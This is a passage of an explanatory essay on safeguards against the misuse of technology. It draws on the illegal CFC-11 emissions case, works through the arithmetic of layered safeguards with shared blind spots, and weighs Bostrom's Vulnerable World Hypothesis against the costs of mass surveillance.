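CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, so 13 remote stations were enough to estimate the global total. The same method would not detect a vial of germs in a freezer or a stolen copy of an AI model, because neither releases anything that a distant station could measure.

The Montreal Protocol gave scientists a clear baseline. Legal production of CFCs for foam was zero, so a sustained rise in emissions needed an explanation. Synthetic DNA and computing power have no such baseline, because legitimate laboratories and companies also order genes from dangerous viruses and fill data centres with chips.

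Carbon tetrachloride was a chokepoint in China, and the government was able to send inspectors to control it. Companies that make DNA are a similar chokepoint. The American screening policy NSTM-6 relies on them, but it covers only federally funded buyers. There is no comparable chokepoint for an AI model that people have already downloaded. A government that is itself the offender, as the Soviet Union was with biological weapons, will not send inspectors to stop its own programme.

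The foam makers were also easier to deter than terrorists. They wanted cheap foam and had legal alternatives, so a fine or a lost shipment could make the crime unprofitable. They broke the law for profit and did not intend to damage the ozone layer, so this was not misuse in the strict sense.

Finally, the safeguards had time to work. Emissions rose from about 2013, the study appeared in 2018 and emissions fell sharply by 2019. The scientific panel estimated in 2022 that the illegal production would delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years, and of ozone worldwide by about one year. A response that took six years would be too slow for an engineered epidemic that doubled every three days.

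Even this success depends on continued funding. After the CFC-11 case, the treaty's members began to expand measurement of such gases in key regions, according to the University of Bristol. But *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

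Good measurement also reveals harm that the law permits. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of these gases would escape. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports that the team now projects 3.6%, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. These legal emissions may therefore do more damage than the illegal factories did, and no inspector can fine anyone for them until the members change the treaty.

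### The arithmetic of layers

Safeguards are more powerful when each can stop an attack without help from the others. If three independent safeguards each stop 80% of attempts, the share that gets through is:

**0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%**

In the chain above, the same three 80% success rates gave only a 51% chance of punishment. A station that detects a gas, a team that traces it and an inspector who closes the factory count as one layer, because all three must succeed.

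Now suppose that one attempt in ten lies beyond the reach of all three safeguards, perhaps because the attacker is a trusted insider or works for a government that ignores the rules:

**0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8% ≈ 10.7%**

Suppose three safeguards each stop 80% of attempts to misuse a technology. If they fail independently, 0.8% of attempts succeed. If instead all three miss the same 10% of attempts, and each independently stops 80% of the rest, about 10.7% succeed, more than 13 times as many. A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would lower that only to about 10.1%, whereas halving the blind spot would lower it to about 5.8%. It is usually better to find out whom the existing safeguards miss than to add another of the same kind.

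Testing each safeguard separately can hide the problem. In this example, each one stops 80% of the 90% of attempts it can reach, or 72% of all attempts. An evaluator who assumed the three were independent would predict that 2.2% of attempts get through, about a fifth of the true figure.

The four safeguards have different blind spots, which is the main reason to combine them.

| | Law | Inspectorate | Early warning | Education |
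|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches best | People and companies that a court can punish | Declared sites and licensed companies | Anyone whose actions leave a sign that someone collects | Possible victims and conscientious professionals |
| Often misses | Governments and offenders abroad | Undeclared sites and lone insiders | Small, secret preparations | Determined attackers |
| Speed | Months to decades to adopt | Days to years between visits | Minutes to weeks | Minutes to teach, but the benefit may fade |
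| Cost | Falls largely on sellers and honest buyers | About $3,400 per American workplace inspection | About $87 million a year for BioWatch | Mostly people's time, rarely measured |
| Evidence | Fairly good for removing deadly products from sale, weak for weapons bans | Randomised trials on injuries and pollution, case histories on weapons | Good for detecting nuclear tests, weak for harm prevented | Trials show small gains for possible victims, with little evidence on refusals |
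| Typical failure | Nobody detects the offence, or offenders find a substitute | The illegal work happens elsewhere | False alarms, or nobody acts | People learn the lesson but behave as before |

A warning system or a whistleblower can help most at undeclared sites, where inspectorates are weak. An insider who works alone and buys nothing may escape all four safeguards.

### What safeguards cost in liberty

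A government usually has to watch more people to detect misuse it currently misses. Pharmacy logs, reports of suspicious DNA orders and AI companies' account checks almost always concern innocent people.

The harm to each person is small if an official clears them quickly, but it grows if the records are kept for years or other agencies can use them for other purposes. A purchase log can still help to trace a bomb ingredient even if police need a judge's permission to search it and the shop must delete it after a fixed time. Rewards for informers carry a different risk, because they tempt people to make false accusations. China could guard against this by testing the accused company's foam in a laboratory, but no laboratory test can show whether a neighbour intends to commit mass murder.

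### If anyone could build the bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered "easy nukes", atomic bombs that can be made with only glass, metal and a battery instead of plutonium or enriched uranium.

The four safeguards would fail badly in that world. A ban would not deter people who were willing to die. Access controls would not work because every home would contain the ingredients, and inspectors could not visit every kitchen. A warning would usually come after the explosion. Scientists who tried to educate their colleagues about the danger would also spread the recipe.

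If one person in a million tried to use such a bomb each year, a population of 8 billion would produce 8,000 attempts. Three independent layers that each stop 80% of attempts would let 64 through, and the layers with a blind spot would let through about 860.

Bostrom uses such cases to argue that some inventions would require far-reaching surveillance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, someone may discover an easy way for individuals to cause mass destruction.
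2. Among billions of people, a few will want to use it, even at great cost to themselves.
3. Today's police cannot reliably stop nearly all of them in time.
4. Such a discovery would therefore almost certainly devastate civilisation. (He sets the bar at the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.)
5. Nobody can realistically halt all research or change everyone's motives.
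6. General protection therefore requires surveillance that can stop almost every attempt, and in some cases it must exist before the discovery.

Bostrom leaves open whether such an invention is possible, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. The claim about motives is hard to dispute, since Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought weapons of mass destruction. Reducing the number of would-be attackers would help, but even a 99% reduction in the example above would leave 80 attempts a year.

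The claim about halting research holds for research in general but is weaker for particular lines of work. Biologists, for example, have already given up plans to make mirror bacteria. Bostrom himself accepts that narrower measures, such as licensing and having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, would give partial protection against some dangers.

A government that can watch everyone can also find its critics. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and used them largely against peaceful dissent. Governments have also committed some of the worst misuses of technology, including the Soviet biological weapons programme and Syria's sarin attacks, and surveillance would not restrain the people who controlled it. Bostrom replies that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably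 accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. That seems right once the danger is known, but it is much less persuasive if the surveillance has to be in place before then, because people would be accepting a serious risk of tyranny to guard against an invention that may never arrive.

To hold 8,000 attempts a year down to one success, surveillance would have to stop 99.99% of them. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, that would be 80,000 innocent people, compared with about 22 real attackers. Every country would also have to take part, or attackers would move to one that did not. Governments have not managed to get inspectors back to Iran's enriched uranium, so monitoring private homes worldwide looks far beyond what they could achieve.

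Societies can also build resilience, making attacks less destructive instead of trying to stop every attacker. Bostrom allows that a period of vulnerability can end when affordable protection becomes available. Defenses against engineered germs include faster vaccines, better masks and cleaner indoor air. These would also save lives in natural epidemics and require little surveillance, but they might fail against an unusually fast or unfamiliar germ. There may be no adequate protection against nuclear explosions, so resilience might not save the world of easy nukes.

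If anyone could build a mass-killing weapon at home, the four safeguards would not be enough, and surveillance would probably fail too. No known weapon is that easy to make. While that remains true, the argument is a strong reason for governments to protect chokepoints and invest in resilience, but a much weaker reason to monitor everyone.
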